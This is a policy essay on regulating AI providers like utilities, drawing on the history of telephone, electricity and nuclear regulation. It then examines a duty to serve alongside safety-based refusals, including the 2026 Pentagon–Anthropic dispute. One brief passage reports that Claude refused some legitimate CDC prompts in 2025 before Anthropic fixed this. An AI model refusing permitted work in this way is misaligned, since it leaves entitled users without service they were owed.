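In the early 1870s, grain from much of the Midwest passed through Chicago, where nine firms together fixed the price of storing it. Illinois capped the charge at two cents a bushel for the first 30 days. Munn & Scott, which ran a grain elevator, charged more and operated without a licence, and a court fined the firm $100. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the firm argued before the US Supreme Court that the law deprived it of property without due process, and lost by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Waite held that owners who put their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control of that use.

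Waite acknowledged that grain elevators were a new and fast-growing business, but he did not think the state needed a precedent for exactly this kind of law. Justice Field objected that the public has an interest in almost every business, so by Waite's reasoning a legislature could also fix house rents. Sitaraman's family-resemblance test for utilities has a similar problem.

For several decades the US Supreme Court moved towards Field's position. By 1898 it was letting judges decide whether a regulated price gave a company a fair return on the fair value of its investment. In 1927 it struck down a New York limit on the resale price of theatre tickets and warned that the language in *Munn* applied only to that case.

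The US Supreme Court changed direction in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934). During the Depression, New York set a minimum shop price of nine cents for a quart of milk. Nebbia, a Rochester grocer, was convicted of selling two quarts and a five-cent loaf of bread for 18 cents, the minimum price for the milk alone. The Court upheld the conviction. It held that there is "no closed class or category" of businesses subject to price control, and that a business need not be a utility or a monopoly to have its prices regulated. A price rule is constitutional unless it is arbitrary, discriminatory or clearly irrelevant to a policy the legislature is free to pursue.

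Congress could therefore probably control AI prices whether or not anyone calls AI a utility, although a company could still challenge a price too low to give it a reasonable return. Price control can also protect sellers. In *Nebbia*, New York punished a grocer for charging too little because it wanted dairy farmers to earn more.

### How AT&T became a regulated monopoly

The American telephone industry was competitive before it was a regulated monopoly. Alexander Graham Bell's patents began to expire in 1893, and thousands of independent companies soon entered the market. AT&T's share fell from 95% in 1894 to 49% in 1907, while the number of telephones rose from 270,000 to about six million, according to *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai at TechFreedom's Forum* (Pai, 2013). But rival systems often didn't connect, so in hundreds of towns a shop that wanted to reach every customer needed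 two telephones.

AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, thought a single regulated system would serve the country better, and AT&T bought many of its rivals. In December 1913, facing a federal antitrust case, the company offered a settlement known as the Kingsbury Commitment. AT&T promised to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, to stop buying competitors when a federal regulator objected, and to let independent companies connect to its long-distance lines. In *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*, President Wilson (1913) called it "very gratifying" that AT&T had volunteered the settlement.

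The promises did little to preserve competition. According to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*, an independent company's customers could make long-distance calls only over AT&T's wires, through its operators, and for an extra ten cents. From 1917 the Justice Department let AT&T buy a competitor if it sold an equal number of lines to independents elsewhere. The companies swapped customers until many towns had only one system. In 1921 Congress passed a law that made mergers easier, and regulators approved 271 of the next 274 purchases. By 1939 AT&T had 83% of the country's telephones.

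Pai regards the commitment as a case of a company using regulation to protect itself. *100th Anniversary of the Kingsbury Commitment* more favourably describes it as one of the first federal actions to recognise that competing networks need to connect. Connection helped the independents' customers, but the terms of connection discouraged anyone from building a second long-distance network. Officials made matters worse by relaxing the limit on purchases. Something similar could happen to the accord that AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026, which is also voluntary.

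The Communications Act of 1934 put this near-monopoly under a new regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The act required telephone companies' charges and practices to be just and reasonable and banned unreasonable discrimination between customers. Under this system, the share of American homes with a telephone rose from less than 40% in 1940 to about 90% in 1970. Rising incomes account for some of that growth, but a company that had to serve remote homes at regulated prices probably reached more of them than it would have if it could choose its customers.

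### Opening the telephone network

Regulation did not stop AT&T from banning any telephone attachment it hadn't supplied. The ban covered Thomas Carter's Carterfone, which linked a telephone to a two-way radio so that a caller could speak to someone in a vehicle or at a remote site. Carter sold about 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966. AT&T and other telephone companies told customers that they could face penalties for using one.

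In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), the FCC struck down AT&T's ban on connecting other suppliers' devices to its telephone network because the ban covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones. AT&T argued that it couldn't be responsible for the network unless it controlled every part. The FCC replied that the company could exclude harmful devices and publish technical standards, but could not insist on being the only supplier.

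AT&T's new rules still barred customers from using their own signalling equipment, and critics said the ban assumed harm without proof. AT&T also made many customers rent a protective device. The FCC solved this in the later 1970s by publishing standards that any manufacturer could meet. Cybertelecom (2016) credits *Carterfone* with opening the network to fax machines, answering machines and modems, and so helping to make the internet possible.

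The Justice Department sued in 1974 to break up AT&T. Under the settlement, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies on 1 January 1984 and kept its long-distance business. MCI and other long-distance companies had depended on AT&T, their rival, to connect their calls to local customers. After the break-up, the local companies had no long-distance business to favour and had to give every carrier equal access. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to less than half by 1997. Long-distance prices also fell, though much of the early decline came from cuts in the fees that carriers paid for local connections. Most households still had only one local company to choose from.

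The Kingsbury Commitment and the merger law of 1921 entrenched AT&T, and the Communications Act of 1934 accepted AT&T's position while limiting how the company could use it. *Carterfone* and the break-up reduced customers' dependence on AT&T but not their dependence on the telephone.

#### Keeping the same number

Before May 1993, an American business that changed its toll-free provider also had to change its number, which it had usually printed on its stationery and advertisements. Viard studied 219 AT&T contracts from before and after the rules changed to let businesses keep their numbers. The price of toll-free calls fell by about 14% for the average customer. Prices did not change significantly in contracts that covered only services customers could already move freely, and this comparison group makes the evidence strong. The case is also relevant to AI because the toll-free market was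 growing quickly, and switching costs might have been expected to keep prices low in such a market.

Mobile customers later gained the right to keep their numbers when they switched operators, and prices fell by less. Cho, Ferreira and Telang (2013), in *The Impact of Mobile Number Portability on Price, Competition and Consumer Welfare*, studied 47 operators in 15 EU countries between 1999 and 2006. They estimate that portability lowered prices by at least 4.15% and accounted for 15% of the increase in consumers' gains from mobile service over those years.

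*Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition* (Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu, 2025) finds that average American wireless prices fell by 5.4% after number portability began in November 2003. But portability began everywhere in the country at once, so prices might have fallen somewhat without it. AT&T, which had the worst service quality in the data, lost 4.2 percentage points of market share, although it cut prices about as much as Verizon, which had the best quality and gained 1.3 points. Heavy users gained the most. *The economic impact of wireless number portability* finds that prices fell by 6.81% on plans with the most minutes and by 0.97% on those with the fewest.

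Whether a portability rule works can depend on its details. Mobile number portability lowered prices in countries where a transfer took less than five days, but not where it took longer. Portability can also lead companies to offer new customers smaller discounts, because customers who can easily leave are worth less to them.

AI customers shouldn't expect the same results from a right to export their data. A business that kept its toll-free number could get almost the same service from another company the next day, but an AI customer has to test the new model first. Portability would probably lower prices most for customers who can test a new model quickly.

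### How regulators set electricity prices

Electricity regulators traditionally start by calculating how much money a company may collect in a year:

Allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × capital base)

Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over its expected life. The capital base is the investment the company has not yet recovered from customers. The regulator divides the allowed revenue by expected sales to get an average price.

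Suppose an AI company spends $10 billion training a model and $4 billion a year running it, and the regulator allows a 10% return. Taxes aside, the allowed revenue depends heavily on how long the regulator expects the model to last.

| Expected life | Operating costs | Depreciation | Return | First-year revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $4 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $15 billion |
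| Five years | $4 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | $7 billion |

If the model does last five years, customers pay a similar total either way, $31 billion if the regulator assumed one year and $33 billion if it assumed five. Under the one-year assumption, however, first-year customers pay for all the training, and later customers pay only the running costs.

The five-year assumption is riskier. If a better model replaces this one after a year, the company will still have $8 billion to recover. The regulator could make customers keep paying for a model that nobody wants, or it could make investors take the loss, who would then probably demand a higher return next time. It could also keep the better model out to protect the company's revenue, which would be the worst outcome for customers.

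Misjudging how long an asset will last matters much less for a power station. With the same costs, a station expected to last 40 years would bring in $5.25 billion in its first year, and one expected to last 30 years would bring in $5.33 billion. The ten-year error changes first-year revenue by less than 2%, whereas the four-year difference in the AI example more than doubles it.

It isn't clear what useful life a regulator should assign to an AI model. On OpenRouter, frontier models lost market share within weeks, but those still on sale a year later typically earned almost as much as before. A regulator would also have to decide whether to include failed training runs in the capital base. Including them would make customers pay for the company's mistakes, but excluding them would give the company less reason to try risky ideas, some of which might produce a much better or safer model.

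Sales are hard to predict too. Suppose the regulator expects customers to use 1,000 trillion tokens in the year and sets a price of $7 per million tokens to bring in the allowed revenue of $7 billion. If usage doubles, the company collects $14 billion. Some of the extra money would pay for more computing, but the rest would be profit that the regulator didn't intend to allow.

### A reward for spending on equipment

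Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson identified a more basic problem in *Behavior of the Firm under Regulatory Constraint* (1962). If a regulator allows a return higher than the company pays to raise money, the company profits from every extra dollar of capital. Its profit above the cost of capital is

(s − r) × K

where s is the allowed return, r is the cost of raising money and K is the capital base. The company can't raise s, so it has a reason to increase K.

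A regulated AI company might be able to meet demand either by buying $1 billion of chips that last five years or by paying engineers $250 million a year to make its models more efficient. If it raised money at 8% and regulators allowed it a 10% return, customers would pay $300 million for the chips in the first year, including $200 million of depreciation and a $100 million return. The engineers would cost customers less, but the company would only recover their salaries, while the chips would earn it $20 million more that year than it paid to finance them. The company would have the same reason to prefer chips to safety researchers, whose salaries are also an operating cost.

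Later economists qualified this argument. William Baumol and Alvin Klevorick pointed out in 1970 that the model predicts too much capital relative to other inputs, not purchases of useless equipment. In 1974 Paul Joskow observed that American regulators did not adjust prices continuously. Between reviews, a company that cut its costs could keep the savings, which gave it a reason to be efficient. Several tests on electricity companies in the mid-1970s found too much capital, but another found no such effect.

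The argument also reverses if the allowed return is too low. A company that pays 15% for capital and earns 10% loses money on each new investment, so it will try to build as little as possible. AI investors face much more risk than the owners of a local power network, so they would probably want a higher return. A regulator that underestimated that return could make a shortage of computing power worse.

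### Did regulation lower electricity prices?

In *What Can Regulators Regulate?* (1962), George Stigler and Claire Friedland compared electricity prices from 1912 to 1937 in American states with and without a commission that controlled rates. After allowing for fuel costs, incomes, city size and the use of hydroelectric power, they found no significant difference.

Stigler and Friedland's conclusion was stronger than their evidence. Sam Peltzman later pointed out that they had understated their own estimate, which was imprecise but suggested lower prices under regulation. George Priest argued in 1993 that many of the supposedly unregulated companies already operated under city contracts that limited their prices. If so, the study was partly comparing state regulation with local regulation. Gregg Jarrell's 1978 study, however, found that the states that set up commissions early had started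 with lower prices and profits, and that both then rose. This suggests that some companies wanted state regulation because it protected them from competition.

Competition has a mixed record too. Many states opened their electricity markets from the late 1990s, and Severin Borenstein and James Bushnell found in 2015 that retail prices afterwards depended more on the cost of natural gas than on the reform. After California opened its market, supplies ran short in 2000, and some generators held back power to raise the price. Wholesale prices rose roughly tenfold, and Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which could not charge households enough to cover them, filed for bankruptcy in 2001. AI customers could also face steep price rises if computing power ran short, even with several providers to choose from.

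Some of the largest gains came from public provision rather than from regulating private companies. In the mid-1930s, only about one in ten American farms got electricity from a power line, because private companies thought the lines would cost too much. The federal government then lent money to cooperatives owned by their customers, and most farms had power by 1950.

The history of the telegraph also supports public provision. Western Union charged 38 cents for ten words when twenty words cost 25 cents in England, where the British Post Office had run the telegraph as a state monopoly since 1870. *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (Frazier, 2026) cites these prices and treats Western Union as a warning about monopoly, but the low English price is hardly evidence for competition.

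### Price caps and quality

Regulators who wanted companies to become more efficient turned to price caps. Britain capped British Telecom's prices in 1984, and the FCC capped AT&T's in 1989. Each year the cap rises by the rate of inflation minus a percentage, called X, for expected productivity gains. A company that cuts its costs faster than expected keeps the difference until the next review, so it has less reason to buy unnecessary equipment.

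The FCC set X at 3% for AT&T. A regulator would struggle to choose a figure for AI because estimates of the yearly fall in prices range from about 40% for list prices to 92% for the cheapest way to reach a fixed test score. Ignoring inflation, if a price started at $10 per million tokens, an X of 40% would cap it at $3.60 after two years, and an X of 92% would cap it at about six cents. The higher cap might have no effect on prices, while the lower one might bankrupt a company that sold anything except the cheapest model.

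A company under a price cap can also raise its profit by letting quality fall. In a 2003 review of American local telephone service, David Sappington found that some measures of quality improved under price caps and similar schemes, while others got worse.

Anna Ter-Martirosyan and John Kwoka (2010) studied 78 American electricity companies between 1993 and 1999 and found that power cuts lasted longer under schemes that rewarded companies for cutting costs. Quality standards offset this effect where regulators also set them. An AI price cap would need similar standards, but the quality of a model is much harder to define than the length of a power cut. For example, a provider could meet a response-time target by using a smaller model that makes more mistakes.

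### Did secure revenue make companies safer?

Regulated electricity companies owned all American nuclear reactors until the late 1990s. States then began opening their electricity markets, and almost half of the 103 reactors went to companies that sold power at market prices. If secure revenue makes companies more careful, these reactors should have become less safe when they lost it.

A reactor costs little to run once built, so its owner loses a great deal of money whenever it shuts down. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a 2,000-megawatt station that runs for 85% of the year rather than 80% earns about $53 million more, nearly all of it profit. A regulated company had much less to gain from keeping a reactor running, because customers usually paid for replacement power during outages.

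*Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10% improvement in the operating performance of nuclear reactors, mainly because reactors spent less time shut down. More reactors also came under companies that ran several. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) reports that studies of electricity reform in other countries found broadly similar results. In India, forced outages fell by 25% when states moved their coal-fired power stations into separate state-owned companies.

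A reactor that runs longer could be less safe if its owner skips maintenance. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared safety changes at reactors that had been sold with changes over the same years at those that had stayed under price regulation. This comparison removes industry-wide trends. The sold reactors had fewer unplanned shutdowns, fires and serious enforcement cases, and their workers received less radiation.

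Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and method. They found a much smaller improvement, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The studies disagree about whether safety improved, but neither found that it got worse. That counts against the idea that an AI company needs guaranteed revenue to operate safely. However, meltdowns are too rare for either study to have measured their risk.

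Hausman warns that the result probably depended on a strong safety regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut down an unsafe reactor, and a company selling at market prices would lose far more from a shutdown than it would have spent on repairs. Profit alone would not make owners careful enough, because their liability for a disaster is limited. A company might also neglect repairs at a reactor it expected to close soon. An AI provider could likewise lose interest in fixing a model it was about to retire, especially if customers had to move to its successor anyway.

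#### The San Bruno explosion

On 9 September 2010, a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. PG&E was a regulated utility, and a state commission set its prices and inspected its pipelines. In its 2011 report, the National Transportation Safety Board blamed a faulty section of pipe that PG&E had installed in 1956. The company's records wrongly described the pipe as seamless. PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the flow of gas. The board also criticised the state commission for failing to notice the company's poor safety management.

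The accident shows that a company may fail to do safety work even when it can charge customers for it, though one accident can't show that regulated companies are less safe than others. A review for the California commission found that, over more than a decade, PG&E had spent less on its gas pipelines than its prices had allowed for. When a regulator fixes prices for several years in advance, the company can keep what it doesn't spend. An AI regulator that included safety testing in a provider's allowed costs would have to check that the provider did the tests and did them well.

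California's utility commission fined PG&E $1.6 billion in 2015, and a jury convicted the company of six federal crimes the following year. But the state couldn't simply close PG&E, because millions of people needed its gas and electricity. Governments will have the same difficulty with an AI provider if its customers can't switch to another.

### Which lessons apply to AI?

The rules that opened the telephone network should transfer best to AI. *Carterfone* regulated the connection to the network and left the design of devices to other companies, so the FCC didn't have to predict the fax machine or the modem. A rule that let customers connect their own tools to any provider's model could likewise remain useful through many changes in the models. The FCC's distinction between harmful and harmless devices would be harder to apply, since a harmless-looking AI request can be one step in a cyberattack.

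Separation worked well for AT&T partly because the boundary between local and long-distance service was fairly stable. The boundary between an AI model and an application is less stable because providers train models to use particular tools, and a later model may include a feature that used to be a separate product. A neutrality rule would avoid drawing that boundary permanently, though it would be hard to enforce.

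Exclusive territories make sense only where a second network would be very wasteful. A second set of power lines down every street would cost a great deal and give customers little, since the electricity is identical. A second AI laboratory also repeats expensive work, but it may find a better method. Frazier's worry that regulation could lock in inferior or less safe models is therefore most serious if the regulator also promises to protect the company's investment.

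Cost-based price control requires long-lasting assets, predictable demand and a product that changes little. Electricity met the last condition, since a kilowatt-hour in 1990 did the same work as one in 1950. Data-centre buildings and their power connections come fairly close to meeting all three, so regulators could probably calculate a reasonable charge for using them. But the chips inside wear out or become obsolete within a few years, and models change even faster. If a cloud company became a monopoly, price control would be much more practical for its buildings than for the models it sold.

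The nuclear evidence should apply to AI in one respect, because a safety regulator that can stop production doesn't need to control prices. Governments could create such a regulator for AI without deciding whether AI is a utility. But a failed reactor usually stops earning money, whereas a faulty model may keep selling, particularly if its mistakes hurt someone other than the customer. An AI regulator would therefore have to rely more on inspection and penalties than on the provider's fear of losing sales.

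## Could a duty to serve conflict with safety?

AI developers often ask what a customer will do with their product, which electricity companies rarely do. Developers limit risk partly by refusing some customers, forbidding some uses, and giving the most dangerous abilities only to people they have checked. A duty to serve could take that discretion away. A provider that had to supply everyone on equal terms might have to sell a customer a model that finds software vulnerabilities, even if it suspected the customer was a criminal.

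The main reply is that duties to serve have always allowed suppliers to refuse service on reasonable grounds, provided they publish those grounds and apply them equally.

### What carriers could refuse

The duty to serve is oldest for common carriers, businesses that offer to transport goods or people for anyone who pays. In the *Nitro-Glycerine Case* (1872), which followed an explosion at Wells Fargo's San Francisco building, the US Supreme Court relied on an English rule that a carrier has no general right to know what is in every parcel but may refuse one it has good reason to think dangerous. Under a 1961 law, telephone companies must cut off a line after the police notify them in writing that someone is using it for illegal gambling. The subscriber gets notice and can challenge the decision in court.

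The traditional exceptions to the duty to serve also allowed the kind of refusal that a neutrality rule is meant to prevent. In *Jencks v. Coleman* (1835), a passenger who worked for a stagecoach line was refused passage on a steamboat because he came aboard to find customers for the line, and the boat's owners had a contract with a competitor. Justice Joseph Story told the jury that a carrier could exclude people who meant to interfere with its business, as well as people who caused disturbances, and the carrier won.

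Carriers have also tried to refuse service on safety grounds and lost. In 2009 the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates American railways, told Union Pacific to quote prices for carrying chlorine over long distances. The railway had argued that the trips were needlessly risky because the buyers had suppliers nearby. But federal safety rules already covered chlorine shipments, and the board would not let the railway substitute its own judgement for those rules. No American agency has written comparable rules for general-purpose AI models, so for now a duty to serve would have to leave more judgements about safety to providers.

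### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026 the Pentagon had looser terms than commercial customers and could use Claude for offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Only the contract imposed these limits. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a model once it was installed.

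In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but wanted to keep two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. The Pentagon refused any restriction beyond the law, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that no supplier would have a veto over it.

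On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

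#### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in the case under the first statute. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its own model. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

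On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The split may be partly due to the wording of the statutes, since the first concerns sabotage by an "adversary" and the second refers to "any person". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, had also pointed out at the hearing that the Pentagon would soon need a newer model. Even if Anthropic couldn't alter an installed model, the Pentagon would have to trust it to supply the next one.

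On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to grant it.

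#### What a duty to serve would have changed

A duty to serve would have required Anthropic to supply the Pentagon on its published terms, which it was willing to do. If those terms barred every customer from using Claude in autonomous weapons, the Pentagon could not have complained of unequal treatment. It could still have argued that the restriction was unreasonable, and a regulator would have had to decide. The limit on autonomous weapons would have been easier to defend than the limit on surveillance, because a regulator can test whether a model is reliable. Whether surveillance law is adequate is a political question, which a regulator might well have left to Congress.

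The duty would not have made the Pentagon buy anything, nor would it have stopped the government from punishing a supplier. Sending the dispute to an independent regulator might have helped, but an agency under the president's control could have ordered Anthropic to give in. Even the Defense Production Act's regulations let a company reject an order if the buyer won't meet the company's regularly established terms of sale, though it is unclear whether limits on use would count as such terms.

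In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but objects to a "mission-critical" AI supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. This objection is strongest if the customer has no other supplier.

#### How hard was Claude to replace?

Claude looked very hard to replace at first. It had been the only model cleared for classified work, according to Fortune (2026). In March, Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) quoted a contractor's estimate that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Maven, Palantir's platform for military intelligence and targeting, used workflows built with Claude Code. Some staff went back to searching data with Excel, while others delayed the change, hoping the dispute would end. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict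 Claude?*, a source close to Palantir said that swapping the models was simple. Most of the difficulty was probably in certifying the replacements and rebuilding the work around them.

The Pentagon took about seven months to move off Anthropic's tools. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the move, said in September that about 90% of classified work had moved and that Maven had switched months earlier. The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by 5 October, about a month after its 180-day deadline. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

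Michael said some users liked the new models better, though he had an interest in presenting the move as a success. He also said that relying on one model had been a mistake. The Pentagon had advantages that a hospital lacks, including orders from the president and several rival suppliers eager for its business. The move ended the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic but not on AI, since it replaced Claude with other companies' models.

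### Giving a dangerous model to defenders first

Equal treatment is easier to reconcile with refusing a use to everyone than with serving some customers before others. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which offered its Mythos model to some customers first, for defensive cybersecurity work. A restricted release like this lets defenders find and fix flaws before attackers can use an equally capable model.

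An equal-treatment rule would not have to forbid giving some customers early access. Electricity companies try to spare hospitals from rolling blackouts because losing power does more harm there than in most homes. By the same reasoning, a provider could serve the maintainers of widely used software before the general public. Choosing between two security companies that do the same work is harder to justify, because early access helps the chosen company win business as well as protect its customers.

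Admitting every qualified defender would be fairer but more dangerous. Suppose each recipient has an independent 0.5% chance of letting an attacker in. The chance that at least one does is about 10% with 20 recipients and about 63% with 200. A provider therefore has a good reason to keep the group small, but that reason could also serve as an excuse for leaving out a competitor. A regulator could ask the provider to publish its selection criteria and set a date for reviewing the restriction.

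The AI neutrality bill would probably allow restricted releases, since it bans only unreasonable discrimination. But its stricter rule against favouring affiliates when computing power is scarce also covers companies that have invested in the provider. Giving Amazon access to Mythos before a comparable company might therefore break that rule, even if Amazon was a sensible choice.

The bill is less detailed about refusals on safety grounds. Ramzanali and Rajan accept that a provider may refuse terrorists and criminals or slow down spammers. Their draft doesn't entitle a refused customer to reasons or an appeal. One exception is also badly worded. Read literally, it excuses providers from protecting against fraud and illegal activity, when it was presumably meant to allow them to do so.

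Even with better wording, the exception would not clearly cover honest customers who ask for something dangerous. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Refusing the same prompts from an unknown laboratory might have been right, but the bill would have required the provider to show that the refusal was reasonable.

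### Speech and property

An American provider could also challenge a duty to serve as unconstitutional. It would probably argue that a model's answers, and the limits on them, are its own speech, which the government cannot compel. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) gives this argument some support. Florida and Texas had restricted how large social media platforms could remove or rank posts. The Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to lower courts, but a majority wrote that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards.

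A regulator could answer a compelled-speech objection with *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). In that case, the Supreme Court let Congress withhold funds from universities whose law schools denied military recruiters equal access, reasoning that hosting recruiters did not make a school say anything. A duty to sell a rival developer access on equal terms looks similar, since the customer writes the prompts and few people would take the answers for the provider's opinions. An order to retrain a model to answer questions it now refuses would be much closer to compelled speech.

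Courts have not settled whether AI output counts as speech. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a platform still makes an expressive choice if it leaves the decision to an AI system. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, was not prepared at that early stage to treat a Character.AI chatbot's output as speech. Judge Lin's ruling doesn't resolve the issue, because it protected Anthropic's criticism of the government rather than Claude's answers.

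The Constitution also bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair payment. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court found that California had done this by letting union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. But the Court distinguished the farms from businesses open to the public, and a provider that sells access to its model resembles such a business. So a duty to serve at a reasonable price would probably survive a challenge on this ground. It would be more vulnerable if the price were too low to allow a reasonable return, or if the provider had kept the model for its own use.

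### A rule with listed grounds for refusal

A legislature could reduce the conflict by listing the reasons for which a large provider may refuse a customer or a use. For example, the list might have four grounds:

1. The law forbids the sale.
2. Specific evidence shows that the customer has used the model for a listed harm, such as breaking into computers, or intends to.
3. The customer wants a restricted ability and has not passed a published security check.
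4. Tests show that the model can't do the job safely enough.

The provider would have five working days to give written reasons, including the ground and the evidence. In an emergency it could cut off access first and explain afterwards. Details that would help an attacker would go only to the regulator. The customer could appeal. Until the regulator decided, the customer would in most cases keep its ordinary service but not the restricted ability. Appeals would cover refused accounts and uses, not every prompt that a filter blocks.

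None of these grounds would have covered the reasons Anthropic gave for cutting off Windsurf, which were limited capacity and the start-up's expected sale to OpenAI. A provider that wanted to exclude a rival would therefore have to find a safety reason.

Suppose a provider sells a security-testing tool, and its rivals build similar tools on its model. Testing a client's defences means trying to break in, so all the tools set off the provider's misuse filter. The provider cites these alarms to refuse its rivals under the second ground but ignores the same alarms from its own tool. Each refusal might look convincing by itself. To detect the abuse, the regulator would have to compare rivals with other customers whose requests set off the filter about as often, as in these invented figures for one year:

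| Share of requests flagged | Rivals refused | Other customers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 8 of 20 (40%) | 15 of 300 (5%) |
| 0.1% or more | 12 of 20 (60%) | 21 of 60 (35%) |

Overall, the provider refused 50% of its rivals and 10% of its other customers. Part of that gap is innocent, because the rivals set off the filter more often. If the provider had treated them like other customers in the same row, it would have refused eight of them (one in the first row and seven in the second) instead of 20. It would have to explain the other 12. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, because at a refusal rate of 5%, eight or more refusals among 20 customers would happen about three times in a million.

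This comparison wouldn't work if the provider had only two or three rivals. In that case, the regulator could run real requests from a rival's tool and from the provider's own tool through the filter, then check whether similar alarms had led to similar decisions. Both checks require audit rights, because the provider holds the records.

The rule would also make refusing a customer more work than serving one, since only a refusal requires evidence and can lead to an appeal. A provider with doubts about a customer might accept the customer anyway to avoid that work. The law could correct for this by protecting refusals made in good faith, even if the regulator later reversed them, and by penalising providers that ignored evidence of misuse.
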